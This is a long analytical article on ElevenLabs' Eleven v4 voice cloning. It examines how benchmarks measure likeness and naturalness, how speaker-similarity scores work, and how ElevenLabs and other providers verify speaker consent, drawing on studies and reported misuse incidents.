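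*It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested ElevenLabs' older Multilingual v2 model and a rival service, Speechify, by cloning speakers with African, American, Australian, British and Indian accents. The researchers asked 250 people to rate how natural the clones sounded and how well they reproduced the accent. Each listener heard only speakers with their own accent, which matters because outsiders might accept an imitation that a native would reject. The researchers also cloned the voices of 26 people from one-minute recordings and interviewed them about the results. They found that the quality of the services differed between accents.

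These results may not hold for v4, which ElevenLabs presumably trained on more varied speech, but the company's warning about rare accents still applies. A longer recording might help somewhat by giving the model more examples of the accent. With only ten seconds, the model relies more on its training data, which has few examples of uncommon accents.

If the cloned voice has to speak a language the speaker doesn't know, the recording contains none of the sounds particular to that language, so the model has to take the pronunciation from other people. A model that simply continues the recording tends to copy the speaker's accent along with the voice.

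When the text was in a different language from the reference recording, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* measured an average drop in similarity of only about 0.05. The drop can be large if the model wasn't trained on the speaker's language. Alania-2, which was trained only on Turkish speech, scored 0.41 when it cloned voices from English recordings. A larger multilingual model that the same company had trained further on Turkish scored 0.64. The gap is wide, though Saygili and colleagues measured it before the last stage of Alania-2's training.

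*Confucius4-TTS*, a system for this task, needs no transcript of the reference recording, so it never receives the speaker's own language as text. It takes a short written instruction for which language to speak. Eleven v4 might work similarly. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that voices no longer drift back towards their source accent, which would fit a model that separates accent from identity more cleanly than its predecessors. Bilingual speakers would be the best test, because listeners could compare a Spanish-speaking clone made from someone's English with that person's own Spanish.

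## How closely the clone resembles the speaker

Publicity for voice models tends to mix up three properties: whether a voice sounds human, whether it sounds pleasant or expressive, and whether it sounds like a particular person. A professional newsreader sounds human and pleasant, but listeners wouldn't mistake the newsreader for someone they know well.

A voice clone is meant to resemble a particular person, and resemblance is harder to test than whether a voice sounds human or pleasant. Listeners can judge those two qualities from the clip alone, but to judge resemblance they must also know the speaker's voice or hear a real recording of it.

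The summary at the top of Rakt's article on Journal du Geek cites a ranking to call Eleven v4 the best text-to-speech AI on the market, then reports that it can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio. Both statements may be true, but many readers will confuse the two and conclude that v4 ranked first at cloning.

### What the tests of Eleven v4 measured

The ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a blind test in which listeners hear two models read the same text and pick the clip they prefer, with no option to declare a tie. The texts cover customer service, entertainment, assistants and knowledge sharing, and some include awkward material such as long number sequences. Most of the published ratings come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the United States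 or Britain. Artificial Analysis equalises the loudness of the clips and takes no money from providers for a listing or a good result.

The contest has two versions. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses ready-made voices from its own provider, so cloning usually plays no part. In the Controlled Voice Arena, all models clone the same reference voices, so that listeners don't vote for a model just because they like the voice it comes with. The English set has eight professional recordings, four American and four British. Models that accept the full recording get it, and the rest get a shorter cut, typically 5 to 10 or 10 to 15 seconds.

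The Controlled Voice Arena uses clones but doesn't test how closely they resemble the speaker. Voters choose between two clips and don't have to compare either with the real speaker. A model that turned a nasal, hesitant speaker into a smooth announcer could win the vote because it had copied the speaker badly. First place in either arena is good evidence that people like how v4 sounds, but very weak evidence that it makes faithful copies.

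Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of votes for the model rated R₁ is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Ranking first on this scale can mean very little. When a model from Alibaba took the lead in June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) put its rating at 1,219, give or take 16, with only 24 points separating the top five. At that gap, the leader would win about 53% of votes against the fifth-place model, a difference most listeners would struggle to notice in daily use.

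ElevenLabs also ran its own blind tests. According to Staniszewski and Dabkowski, about 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models. Their chart shows v4 winning between 65% and 81% of comparisons, depending on the rival. The chart's file name contains "Expressiveness", which suggests that the tests were about delivery and emotion.

On the Elo scale, winning 65% to 81% of votes corresponds to a lead of roughly 110 to 250 points, several times the gap between first and fifth place at Artificial Analysis in June. Perhaps v4 is that far ahead, but a company that tests its own product usually also chooses the rivals, voices and texts, and emotional texts would favor a model built to be emotive.

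Staniszewski and Dabkowski also promise more authentic and consistent voice cloning. This is a claim about likeness, which neither the company's preference tests nor the Artificial Analysis ranking can support. In a suitable test, listeners would hear a real recording of the speaker, then clones from two models, and choose the clone that sounds more like the speaker.

### A ranking of likeness

On 10 September 2026, the voice-model developer Hume AI published the Voice Replication Leaderboard, which ranks models by how closely their cloned voices resemble the originals. *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for the French news site Le Fil IA, summarises the results. Hume AI tested 11 models on 25 reference voices and seven prompts, and three people scored the output from 1 to 5. Fish Audio's s2-pro came first with 4.03, followed by Cartesia's Sonic-3.5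 with 3.70 and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 with 3.68. Eleven v3, then ElevenLabs' newest model, came last with 2.91.

ElevenLabs' older model did much better than v3. ElevenLabs built v3 mainly for expressiveness, which may have reduced likeness. Hu and colleagues found such a trade-off when they trained Qwen3-TTS to speak with more emotion. Eleven v4 is even more emotive, so it could have the same weakness, but ElevenLabs may have developed its new method for capturing speakers' identities to solve this problem. Hume AI published its ranking 18 days before v4 came out, so the ranking doesn't show whether v4 has this weakness.

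Eleven v3 did far better in a test of whether it sounds human. Vapi, which sells software for building voice agents, runs a ranking called the Humanness Index. Two models read the same customer-support text in the same cloned voice, and listeners pick the one that sounds more human. Vapi's *ElevenLabs Eleven v3* listed v3 first on 15 October 2026, with a score of 97, where a real person scores 100. If both rankings are right, v3 sounds convincingly human but often not much like the person it is copying.

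Cartesia's results show the same split. A beta version of its Sonic-3.6 model got Hume AI's highest score for naturalness (4.36) but came only eighth for likeness. According to a headline on Le Fil IA, Sonic-3.6 has also led both of Artificial Analysis' rankings. A model can evidently top those rankings without being especially good at copying a voice, and this may be true of v4 too.

Hume AI's ranking also has weaknesses. It relies on only three raters, and the difference of 0.02 between Sonic-3.5 and Multilingual v2 is surely too small to mean anything. The gap of 0.77 between the two ElevenLabs models is harder to dismiss, because there are 175 clips per model if each of the 25 voices reads all seven prompts.

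Le Fil IA overstates the ranking's independence. Hume AI has its own voice-cloning model, TADA, which works from a short recording, and it sells human ratings to developers, including ratings of cloned voices. These commercial interests are a reason for caution about where Hume AI places its competitors, but they don't easily explain why one ElevenLabs model came third and another last.

Le Fil IA also describes a small comparison by the technology site MarkTechPost that comes closer to testing the ten-second claim. The instant cloning services of seven providers, including ElevenLabs, produced the same two sentences from the same ten-second recording, made in a quiet room. Hume AI's service needs at least 15 seconds, so it got a longer excerpt. One voice and two sentences are too few for a reliable ranking, and MarkTechPost published the comparison a week before v4 came out. Someone could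 repeat the test on v4 in an afternoon, with more voices.

Other public benchmarks are less useful for judging how closely v4's clones resemble the speaker. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench* includes real recordings among its clips, so it measures how often listeners choose a model over a real person, but they judge only which voice sounds more human. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), released two days after v4, covers cloning but focuses on open-source models.

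### The automatic score

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure speaker similarity with a program. An encoder turns a real recording of the speaker into one speaker embedding and the clone's speech into another. The program then calculates the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings a and b, the formula is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

To get a · b, the program multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds the products. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a, and ‖b‖ is the same for b.

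Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the real recording gives a = (0.6, 0.8) and the clone gives b = (0.8, 0.6). Then

a · b = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96,

‖a‖ = √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and ‖b‖ = √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.

The similarity is 0.96 / (1 × 1) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1. The length of the embeddings doesn't affect the score. If the clone's embedding were (1.2, 1.6), it would be twice as long as a but point the same way, so the score would be 1.

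A score of 0.96 can only be compared with scores from the same encoder and the same test recordings, because what counts as high depends on both. It doesn't mean that the voices are 96% alike or that 96% of listeners would be fooled. In the tests of VALL-E, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754 on average. Clones from the leading systems score around 0.8 on AMU-CAI's *Open Voice Cloning Leaderboard*, which uses an encoder based on a speech model called WavLM. The higher score doesn't mean that these clones resemble their speakers more closely than two real recordings of the same person resemble each other.

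Clones can even outscore real recordings on the same test. The developer cabdru reports that clones from a hobby project scored 0.779 on average on a standard test with 1,088 samples, while real recordings of the same speakers scored 0.730 (cabdru, in *ClipCannon Voice Clone Pipeline*). The developer takes this to mean that the AI keeps a speaker's identity more consistent than real recordings do.

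A better explanation is that the score measures similarity to one recording. People sound different when they have a cold, are in a hurry or are in another room. A clone can reproduce these conditions along with the voice, which makes it closer to the reference than another genuine recording would be. The scores of cabdru's individual clones also varied widely around the average, from 0.520 to 0.896.

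A high score doesn't prove that a relative would be fooled. Encoders learn to distinguish between the speakers in their training data, most of whom probably don't sound much alike. A relative may listen for other things, such as how the person laughs or drags out a greeting. The score also covers the whole clip, so one mispronounced name hardly changes it, even though the speaker's daughter would notice at once if the name were hers.

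The test can also be misleading if the model works from a speaker embedding and a similar encoder scores the result. The score then rewards the model for reproducing the features that encoder captures, and errors in other features don't affect it.

A low score doesn't prove that a clone is harmless either. Background noise or an unusual microphone may lower the encoder's score, even though listeners easily overlook them.

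Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives a further reason to prefer human listeners. The company collected more than a million human ratings for a benchmark of over 40 voice models, and found that automated judges agreed with people least on matters such as whether a voice keeps a consistent identity. Automatic scores are still useful for comparing many versions of a model cheaply. 5uck1ess's *tts-bench* sensibly lists separate scores for naturalness, intelligibility and likeness, while treating blind human votes as the ground truth.

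### Experiments with listeners

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested likeness and naturalness separately, using clones from an earlier generation of ElevenLabs' technology. In the likeness test, listeners judged a clone and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80% of the time. In the naturalness test, they correctly identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

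The 80% figure is probably the best available evidence on how closely ElevenLabs' clones resemble their speakers, even though it predates v4. Some of the other 20% may have had nothing to do with the cloning, since people also make mistakes when matching two genuine recordings of a stranger. The 60% figure is about whether the clones sound human. Guessing would give 50%, so the listeners had some ability to recognise AI voices, but not enough to rely on.

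Lavan and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London studied whether AI voices sound human. According to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones Study Finds*, they used ElevenLabs' tool to make 40 clones of real people and 40 generic synthetic voices, and mixed them with real voices. Listeners judged the clones to be real people 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the real voices.

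If clones and real voices are weighted equally, these listeners were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This supports the headline about indistinguishable voices only in the sense that people couldn't tell AI from human. It doesn't show that the clones resembled their sources, because nobody had to judge whether they did, and a clone that sounded like a different person would have passed just as easily.

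Lavan and colleagues did not test clones made from ten seconds of audio. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*, Lavan says the team needed "only a few minutes of voice recordings". With a shorter recording, the clones might have sounded just as human but less like the speakers.

### How clones differ from their sources

PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports an experiment in which two researchers played real British voices and clones of them against background noise. Listeners were not asked how alike the voices sounded, but they understood 54.1% of what the real speakers said and 67.5% of what the clones said. The clones' advantage was consistent across four levels of noise, and it held for elderly listeners, for Americans, and with a filter that imitates a cochlear implant.

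An exact copy would be as hard to understand as the original, so the clones must have changed something about the speech, most likely by making it clearer or more regular. This is useful in a railway announcement, but it makes a clone less accurate if the speaker normally mumbles.

Clones are also less accurate for hoarse voices. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* summarises a study of 12 speakers, half of whom had dysphonia, a condition that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. The researchers used a commercial system to clone each speaker from about a minute of speech. The system copied the healthy voices well but was worse at capturing the acoustic complexity of the disordered ones. The sample is small, but the result fits ElevenLabs' own warning about unusual voices. People with a voice disorder may get a healthy-sounding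 clone that their family doesn't recognise.

Clones can also lose the speaker's accent, which for many speakers is one of the first things friends would mention in describing their voice. *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* used a program that classifies English accents to compare speakers with their clones. For 78% of the non-native speakers, the program classified the ElevenLabs clone as having a native English accent. The figure was also 78% for Chatterbox, another voice-cloning model, and 100% for Coqui-XTTS. The classifier may miss traces of an accent that people would hear, so the real losses could be smaller.

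It is unclear how v4 would do on this test. A Polish woman who records herself in English presumably wants her clone to keep her Polish accent in English. The model would have to preserve that accent in English and, as ElevenLabs promises, remove it when she switches to Spanish.

In another experiment, the researchers used Chatterbox to clone each speaker, then cloned the clone, and so on for 50 rounds. The voices drifted in a consistent direction, whereas random errors might have partly cancelled out. Their pitch rose, they lost their similarity to the original speakers, and in the end the embeddings of men and women were indistinguishable. The model pulls different voices towards the same kind of voice, a bias that is easy to miss in a single copy but becomes visible with repetition. This may help explain why clones can sound so good to strangers, since removing a speaker's oddities can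 make the voice more agreeable as well as less like the speaker.

### Familiar voices and telephone calls

The listeners in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues and by Lavan and colleagues didn't know the speakers. A mother or an old friend might be much better at telling a clone from the real speaker, because they know how the speaker laughs, argues and hesitates. A clone made from ten seconds of calm speech can't reliably reproduce these habits.

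But familiarity could also make people more forgiving. Relatives are used to recognising each other through a heavy cold or a bad connection, so they may blame an odd-sounding sentence on something similar. The results for strangers don't show which effect is stronger.

Clones are probably harder to spot over a traditional phone line than through headphones, because the line cuts off high frequencies that include some of the detail that could distinguish a clone from the real speaker. A long call makes a clone easier to spot, since every sentence gives the listener another chance to notice a strange pause or a laugh that doesn't fit.

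Researchers could test the ten-second claim directly by recruiting pairs of friends or relatives and using v4 to clone one member of each pair twice, once from ten seconds of speech and once from two minutes. The other member would then hear real and cloned sentences, some calm and some emotional, over a telephone line and say which were real. Comparing the results for the two clones would show how much likeness is lost with the shorter recording.

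Even this test would probably overstate how alert people are to clones, because participants asked to sort real voices from artificial ones know that some are artificial. Someone who answers the phone at home usually isn't listening for a clone.

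## Consent and how it is checked

If listeners can't reliably recognise a clone, the best time to protect a speaker is before anyone makes one. Consent to cloning is a speaker's permission for a particular person or company to make and use a clone of their voice. It has to come from someone entitled to give it and cover the intended use, and it should be clear whether the speaker can withdraw it.

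Someone who owns a recording still needs the speaker's consent to clone the voice in it. A guest on a radio program agreed to answer some questions, not to let the station generate new speech in their voice. Consent to one use also doesn't cover every other use. A teacher who lets her school clone her voice for online lessons hasn't agreed to its use in advertisements. If she changes her mind about the lessons, the school can delete the clone, but the published lessons will remain, so an agreement about withdrawal has to cover existing audio as well as the clone.

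A cloning service has very little information about whether the speaker consented. It receives an audio file from a customer it doesn't know and has to decide whether to clone the voice in it.

### Four kinds of evidence

A consent attestation is the user's statement, usually a ticked box, that they are allowed to clone the voice. The provider learns from it only that the user made the statement, and nothing about the speaker. It may still prompt an honest user to ask the speaker first, and if the user is dishonest, the provider can hold the false declaration against them.

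A provider can also check that a live person is present, typically by having someone read aloud a text that the service has just chosen, which an old recording is unlikely to contain. If the check works, it confirms that someone took part at that moment, but it doesn't identify them.

A voice match compares the reading with the uploaded audio, probably using speaker embeddings like those researchers use to score clones. Together with proof of presence, a match is good evidence that the speaker took part in making the clone. It still isn't quite permission, because someone who reads out a sentence about the weather hasn't agreed to anything and may not know what the reading is for.

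A speaker can record a statement of permission that names the company and the permitted uses, and the provider can keep it in case of a dispute. But without a voice match, the provider can't tell whether the person giving permission is the person in the uploaded file.

If the speaker reads aloud a fresh sentence stating their consent, one recording can show that they are present, that their voice matches the sample, and that they give permission. The recording only documents what the speaker wanted that day, so a provider that takes withdrawal of consent seriously also needs a way for speakers to object later.

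### What ElevenLabs requires for an instant clone

ElevenLabs' documentation is inconsistent about whether an instant clone needs more than an attestation. In its step-by-step guide, ElevenLabs asks only for the user's confirmation, but in its general explanation of cloning, it writes that both the instant and professional methods include verification through Voice Captcha, its read-aloud check.

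The developer documentation covers Voice Captcha only for professional clones. ElevenLabs' *Get PVC verification captcha* describes how a program fetches the text check, and *Verify PVC verification captcha* describes how it submits the user's recording.

According to the late November 2026 version of *Create IVC voice*, ElevenLabs' developer reference page for instant clones, a program that creates a clone receives the new voice's ID and a true-or-false value for whether the voice "requires verification". The only circumstance ElevenLabs gives for requiring verification is that the samples match a protected voice in the Voice Library, its collection of voices shared by users. The customer must then either verify the clone before using it or add the library voice to their account instead.

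The June 2026 version of the same reference included the verification value but not the library match. ElevenLabs therefore documented the library match between June and November, and may have introduced it then. It should help narrators who have put their voices in the library, but not the many people who have only posted a few videos online.

So ElevenLabs requires verification for an instant clone in at least one situation. A true-or-false value would fit a check that applies only to some clones. But ElevenLabs doesn't explain in the reference what else triggers verification, or whether the check is Voice Captcha or something different. The claim that every instant clone includes Voice Captcha still conflicts with the user guide.

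The developer reference lists no consent field for instant clone requests. A request contains the audio files and a name for the voice, with optional fields for a description, labels and noise removal. ElevenLabs' terms and safety policies make the person creating the clone responsible for having authorisation, and developers presumably accept this duty when they agree to the terms.

None of this seems to depend on v4, since any check at creation comes before the user picks a model.

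ElevenLabs' marketing adds to the confusion, because a customer could easily come away believing that nobody can make an instant clone without passing Voice Captcha. On a page from before v4, *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, the company promises that Voice Captcha "prevents unauthorized cloning", but elsewhere on the page it names only Professional Voice Cloning as requiring the check. A newer page, which advertises more than 90 languages, still lists Voice Captcha among the protections for customers' voices.

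Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the instant method since v4 came out. A useful test would need several consenting volunteers, including some with voices in the library, and would record what the service required each time. One person cloning their own voice would learn only how the service handles that voice.

### How Voice Captcha works

ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* says that customers may make professional clones only of their own voice, even if someone else has agreed to be cloned. A publisher who wants a professional clone of an author's voice must ask the author to create and verify it on the author's own account, then share it through a private link.

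The check comes after the customer has uploaded the training audio. An older ElevenLabs blog post, *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, describes the steps. The service displays a text, and the customer has ten seconds to read it aloud. Software then compares the voice in this recording with the one in the uploaded audio. If they match, the clone proceeds to training. If they don't, the customer can try four more times, then has to ask the company to verify the voice manually. The number of attempts and the time limit may have changed since.

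Customers who use up their attempts can now wait 24 hours and try again, or contact support, who will reset the attempts if everything looks correct. ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* describes a function that developers can also use to send supporting documents and a written explanation. An unverified clone stays a draft, and the customer needs support's help to delete it within 24 hours of the latest attempt.

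Genuine customers can fail verification because of how they record. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises them to make the new recording sound like the uploaded audio, without background noise, and to speak in a similar style. It also advises reading each line only once, because repeating a line can cause a failure. The recordings are harder to compare if a customer uploads studio narration and then reads the text into a laptop in a kitchen.

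ElevenLabs doesn't publish error rates for Voice Captcha, but every check of this kind sometimes rejects the right person (a false rejection) and sometimes accepts the wrong one (a false acceptance). The provider chooses how similar two recordings must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users and wrongly accepts 1% of impostors. If 10,000 genuine users and 100 impostors take it, then

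10,000 × 0.03 = 300 genuine users wrongly refused, and

100 × 0.01 = 1 impostor wrongly accepted.

The check also correctly refuses 99 impostors, so three quarters of the 399 people it refuses are honest. Support staff handling these refusals will mostly deal with annoyed customers, and may be tempted to give people the benefit of the doubt.

Allowing several attempts changes both numbers. If each person had five tries and the tries were independent, a genuine user would almost never fail all of them (0.03⁵, or about 2 in 100 million). But an impostor's chance of passing at least once would rise to

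1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049,

so about five of the 100 would get through instead of one. Real attempts aren't independent, because a customer with a bad cold has the same cold on the next try. Still, the number of attempts a provider allows matters as well as the accuracy of each comparison.

ElevenLabs writes that verification can't guarantee that the recording really belongs to the requester, "only that the requester was present and actively participating". Of the four kinds of evidence, Voice Captcha is meant to supply presence and a match between two voices, but the company vouches only for presence. This statement is a better guide to the check than the marketing claim that it prevents unauthorised cloning.

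### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit product-testing organisation, examined the consent checks of six voice-cloning companies in March 2025, eighteen months before v4. It announced the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. Brookman (2025) explained the method to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers picked companies with free or cheap tools and differing safeguards, then tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each tool, using publicly available audio.

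Researchers easily cloned voices with four of the six products they tested: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. None of the four had a technical way to check that the speaker had agreed. The researchers only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the customer to speak a specific phrase first.

It hardly matters that the researchers used only one employee's voice, because a single successful clone shows that a barrier was missing. The "four out of six" figure is less informative because Consumer Reports chose the companies to represent a range of practices, so the proportion in the whole industry could be higher or lower.

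NBC Miami gave a harsher count, reporting that five of the six had safeguards that were easy to get around and that only Descript's was somewhat effective. The counts differ because Brookman credits Resemble AI with making misuse harder. Both descriptions can be right, since a check may slow people down without stopping them.

ElevenLabs charged $5 to make a clone, while Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both to open an account and make one. A payment gives the provider a way to trace the user, though it doesn't show that the speaker agreed. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect card details for that reason. Before v4, ElevenLabs advertised instant cloning on its free plan with no credit card required. If that offer still stands, the company has given up this small advantage over those competitors.

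Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports ElevenLabs' reply to the researchers' criticism. The company said it already screened customers, used Voice Captcha and blocked certain famous voices, and that it was adding signed records to its audio. Yet the researchers had only needed to tick a box to make their clone. Both accounts can be true if Voice Captcha applied only to professional clones at the time, but then it did not answer the criticism.

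Since then, ElevenLabs has documented the library match, and Speechify has made a larger change. Speechify used to let developers declare that a speaker had consented by sending the speaker's name and email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, it ended this option for every developer on 23 September 2026. The speaker must now read out a single-use phrase, and the service checks both the words and the voice. Speechify normally gives developers 12 months to adapt to a change but allowed much less here because it considers cloning without a consent check a safety liability. Voices already cloned under the old rule still work.

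In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to act against Speechify. Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint, which argues that a self-certification box is deceptive as well as weak, because customers take it for a real safeguard. It targets Speechify's consumer products, while the September change covers its developer interface. Speechify doesn't mention the complaint in its explanation of the change, and the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

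### What other providers ask for

Google began offering voice replication five days before ElevenLabs released v4, on the same day that Speechify ended asserted consent. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Flash TTS model can recreate a voice from a 30-second sample. The customer must also supply a recording of the voice's owner giving consent, and the system checks that the same person speaks in both recordings before it creates the voice.

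Google asks for three times as much audio as ElevenLabs' minimum, plus a consent recording. But it is more flexible than ElevenLabs is about professional clones, because a customer can clone another person's voice if that person has recorded their permission.

Microsoft similarly requires speakers to record a statement for its personal voice feature, acknowledging that the customer will create and use a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft also uses the statement to verify that the same person speaks in the voice data. OpenAI asks for a consent recording separate from the voice sample, and lets only eligible customers create voices from recordings. Customers must talk to OpenAI's sales team to get access, so OpenAI can turn them down before they upload anything.

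| Service | What the speaker records for the check | Can a customer clone someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant | Unclear, because the documentation conflicts | Yes, after confirming right and consent |
| ElevenLabs, professional | A given text, matched to the voice | No, the speaker must make the clone and share it |
| Speechify, for developers | A single-use phrase, matched to the voice | Yes, if the speaker reads the phrase |
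| Google Flash TTS | Spoken consent, matched to the voice | Yes, if the speaker records consent |
| Microsoft personal voice | A consent statement, matched to the voice | Yes, if the speaker records the statement |
| OpenAI custom voices | Spoken consent | Yes, if the customer is eligible |

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate". For each session, a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud. In one, the speaker agrees to the use of their voice with a named cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, and supplies a variety of vowels and consonants. Cloning begins only after speech recognition software confirms that the speaker has read the right text.

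In Hugging Face's demonstration, the model clones the voice from the same recording in which the speaker gives consent, so nobody has to check that two recordings are of the same person. This is possible only because current models need so little audio. One of Hugging Face's example texts has 23 words, which take about nine seconds to say at an ordinary pace, just short of the ten seconds that ElevenLabs accepts. A service could get both consent and a usable sample from the same two or three sentences.

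Hugging Face says the gate isn't foolproof and recommends recording directly from a microphone instead of accepting uploaded files. It suggests that later versions could compare speaker embeddings or look for signs of where the audio came from. Once the gate is open, the demonstration lets the user type any text, so the speaker has agreed to the cloning but not to each thing the clone will say. Hugging Face suggests changing the consent sentence to suit other uses, such as keeping the voice for future speech.

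### The case for lighter checks

Most of the people a strict check inconveniences are honest. Reading a text aloud within a time limit is hard for someone who stammers or can't see the screen. A customer without a decent microphone may fail even if they read perfectly. Instant cloning is also meant to be fast, and a teacher who wants to correct one sentence in a recorded lesson won't want to wait 24 hours after a failed check.

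A third party may also have legitimate permission to clone a voice. For example, an author might sign a contract that lets a publisher narrate her next three books with a clone of her voice. The publisher has her consent and probably hours of recorded interviews. An attestation lets it start work immediately, whereas a live check requires the author to record again. Under Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, permission passed on by someone else doesn't count, even if it is well documented.

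These burdens are real, but the two kinds of error affect different people. A genuine customer who fails the check knows about it and can contact support, while a person whose voice a stranger has cloned may never have heard of the service. The Consumer Federation of America says of Speechify that the people at risk are often not its customers, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful provider.

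The argument from speed has also weakened as models need less audio. When cloning took hours of recordings, a provider could reasonably see a consent session as an extra burden on a busy speaker. Now the speaker can record a consent sentence on a phone in ten seconds and send it from anywhere. The author in the example could do this the day she signs the contract. The argument from access is stronger, but it only supports an alternative for people who can't complete the normal check, such as the manual review ElevenLabs offers for professional clones. It doesn't support letting everyone tick a box instead.

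### Hard cases

A patient who is losing the ability to speak has perhaps the best reason to want a clone, and Hugging Face names this use among the technology's main benefits. The patient's consent may be perfectly clear, but a voice match could fail because the best reference recording is from before the illness, and the patient's speech has since become slow or slurred. ElevenLabs advises users to sound like the uploaded audio, which the illness can make impossible. Ideally, the patient records a reference and a consent statement soon after the diagnosis. If it is too late for that, a doctor's letter and a human reviewer are more suitable than another attempt at the captcha. An instant clone that requires only an attestation would also work well, since the family could use ten seconds of an old home video with the patient's permission.

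A dead person cannot read the text, so a service that requires a live speaker refuses everyone who asks to clone his voice, including a widow who wants to hear her husband read a favourite poem. If the service only requires a ticked box, it accepts the widow but would also accept a stranger with the same recording. The best evidence would be the husband's own statement, made while he was alive, of who may use his voice and for what, but few people have left one. His family can say what they think he would have wanted, which is not the same as his consent, and who may decide on his behalf is partly a legal question.

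A child poses the opposite problem, because an eight-year-old can read a short text aloud and pass a voice match but can't be expected to understand what a clone might say in ten years' time. A parent can understand this but wouldn't pass the voice match. A sensible procedure would involve both, with the parent giving permission and the child taking part willingly, but the checks above are designed for a single speaker. The right to withdraw also matters more than usual, because the child may grow up to dislike a decision that someone else made.

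A studio might sincerely believe that it may clone an actor's voice because she signed a contract in 1998 that gave it every right in her recordings. But she agreed to sell her performances, and could hardly have agreed to let a machine she had never heard of generate new ones. ElevenLabs asks customers to confirm that they have both the right and the consent to clone a voice. Even if the old contract gives the studio the right, it probably doesn't show her consent. A new recorded statement would remove the doubt, and if she declines to make one, the studio doesn't have her consent.

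A consent rule is hardest to defend when it applies to parody. A satirist who wants a minister's voice to read out an absurd speech is unlikely to get permission, and satire that needs its target's approval has little value. Human impressionists don't normally ask for permission. But most listeners can tell an impressionist from the minister, while a clip of a good clone can circulate without the context that showed it was a joke. ElevenLabs' confirmation makes no exception for parody, so a satirist without permission can't honestly tick the box, even if the law allows the parody, though they can still hire an impressionist.

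## What ElevenLabs can control after a clone exists

Users can't download an ElevenLabs clone, so they normally have to send the company's service every sentence they want it to speak. Each request includes the text, the voice's ID, and a login or API key that identifies the account. ElevenLabs can log all of this, refuse the request, suspend the account or disable the voice, even years after the user ticked the consent box. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this, because people run the model on their own computers and the developer never sees their requests.

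### The misuse of January 2023

ElevenLabs introduced several of its controls in response to scandals. In January 2023, days after its cloning tool launched in beta, 4chan users posted clips in which celebrities seemed to make racist and homophobic remarks. In one, a voice like Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. The clips may not all have come from ElevenLabs, but Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* reports that a post collecting many of them linked to the company's platform.

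On 30 January, ElevenLabs asked Twitter users for suggestions. It was considering whether to require payment details or an ID, have users read out a given text, or close the tool and approve every clone by hand. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that the company blamed "free anonymous accounts" and chose to restrict cloning to paying customers. ElevenLabs admitted that this wouldn't always prevent abuse, but expected it to make users less anonymous and more careful.

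The company also said it had always been able to trace any clip to a specific user. If so, tracing didn't deter the people responsible for the scandal. Tracing leads only to an account, and a free account may reveal little more than an email address. The paywall made tracing more useful by adding card details, but ElevenLabs later weakened this protection by advertising free instant cloning again.

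In TechTarget's *ElevenLabs and the risks of voice-generating AI*, Staniszewski said that checks requiring users to read out specific words are open to tampering and could become less reliable. ElevenLabs nevertheless adopted one, Voice Captcha, for professional clones.

### Blocked voices

The next scandal was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden. Until then, ElevenLabs had let users clone politicians' voices for humour or mockery if listeners could tell it was parody, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen's *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (2024). In February, ElevenLabs drew up a list of "no-go" voices, starting with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. The journalist Nover reports in *Hello?* that the company planned to extend the list to other languages and elections.

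The block acts when someone tries to create a clone. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes it as a safeguard that detects and prevents clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures. The company doesn't explain the method, but it could compare the speaker embedding of the uploaded audio with those of the protected voices. ElevenLabs also says that banned voices are "no longer usable", so the block can also apply to existing clones. It can't affect audio that a user has already saved.

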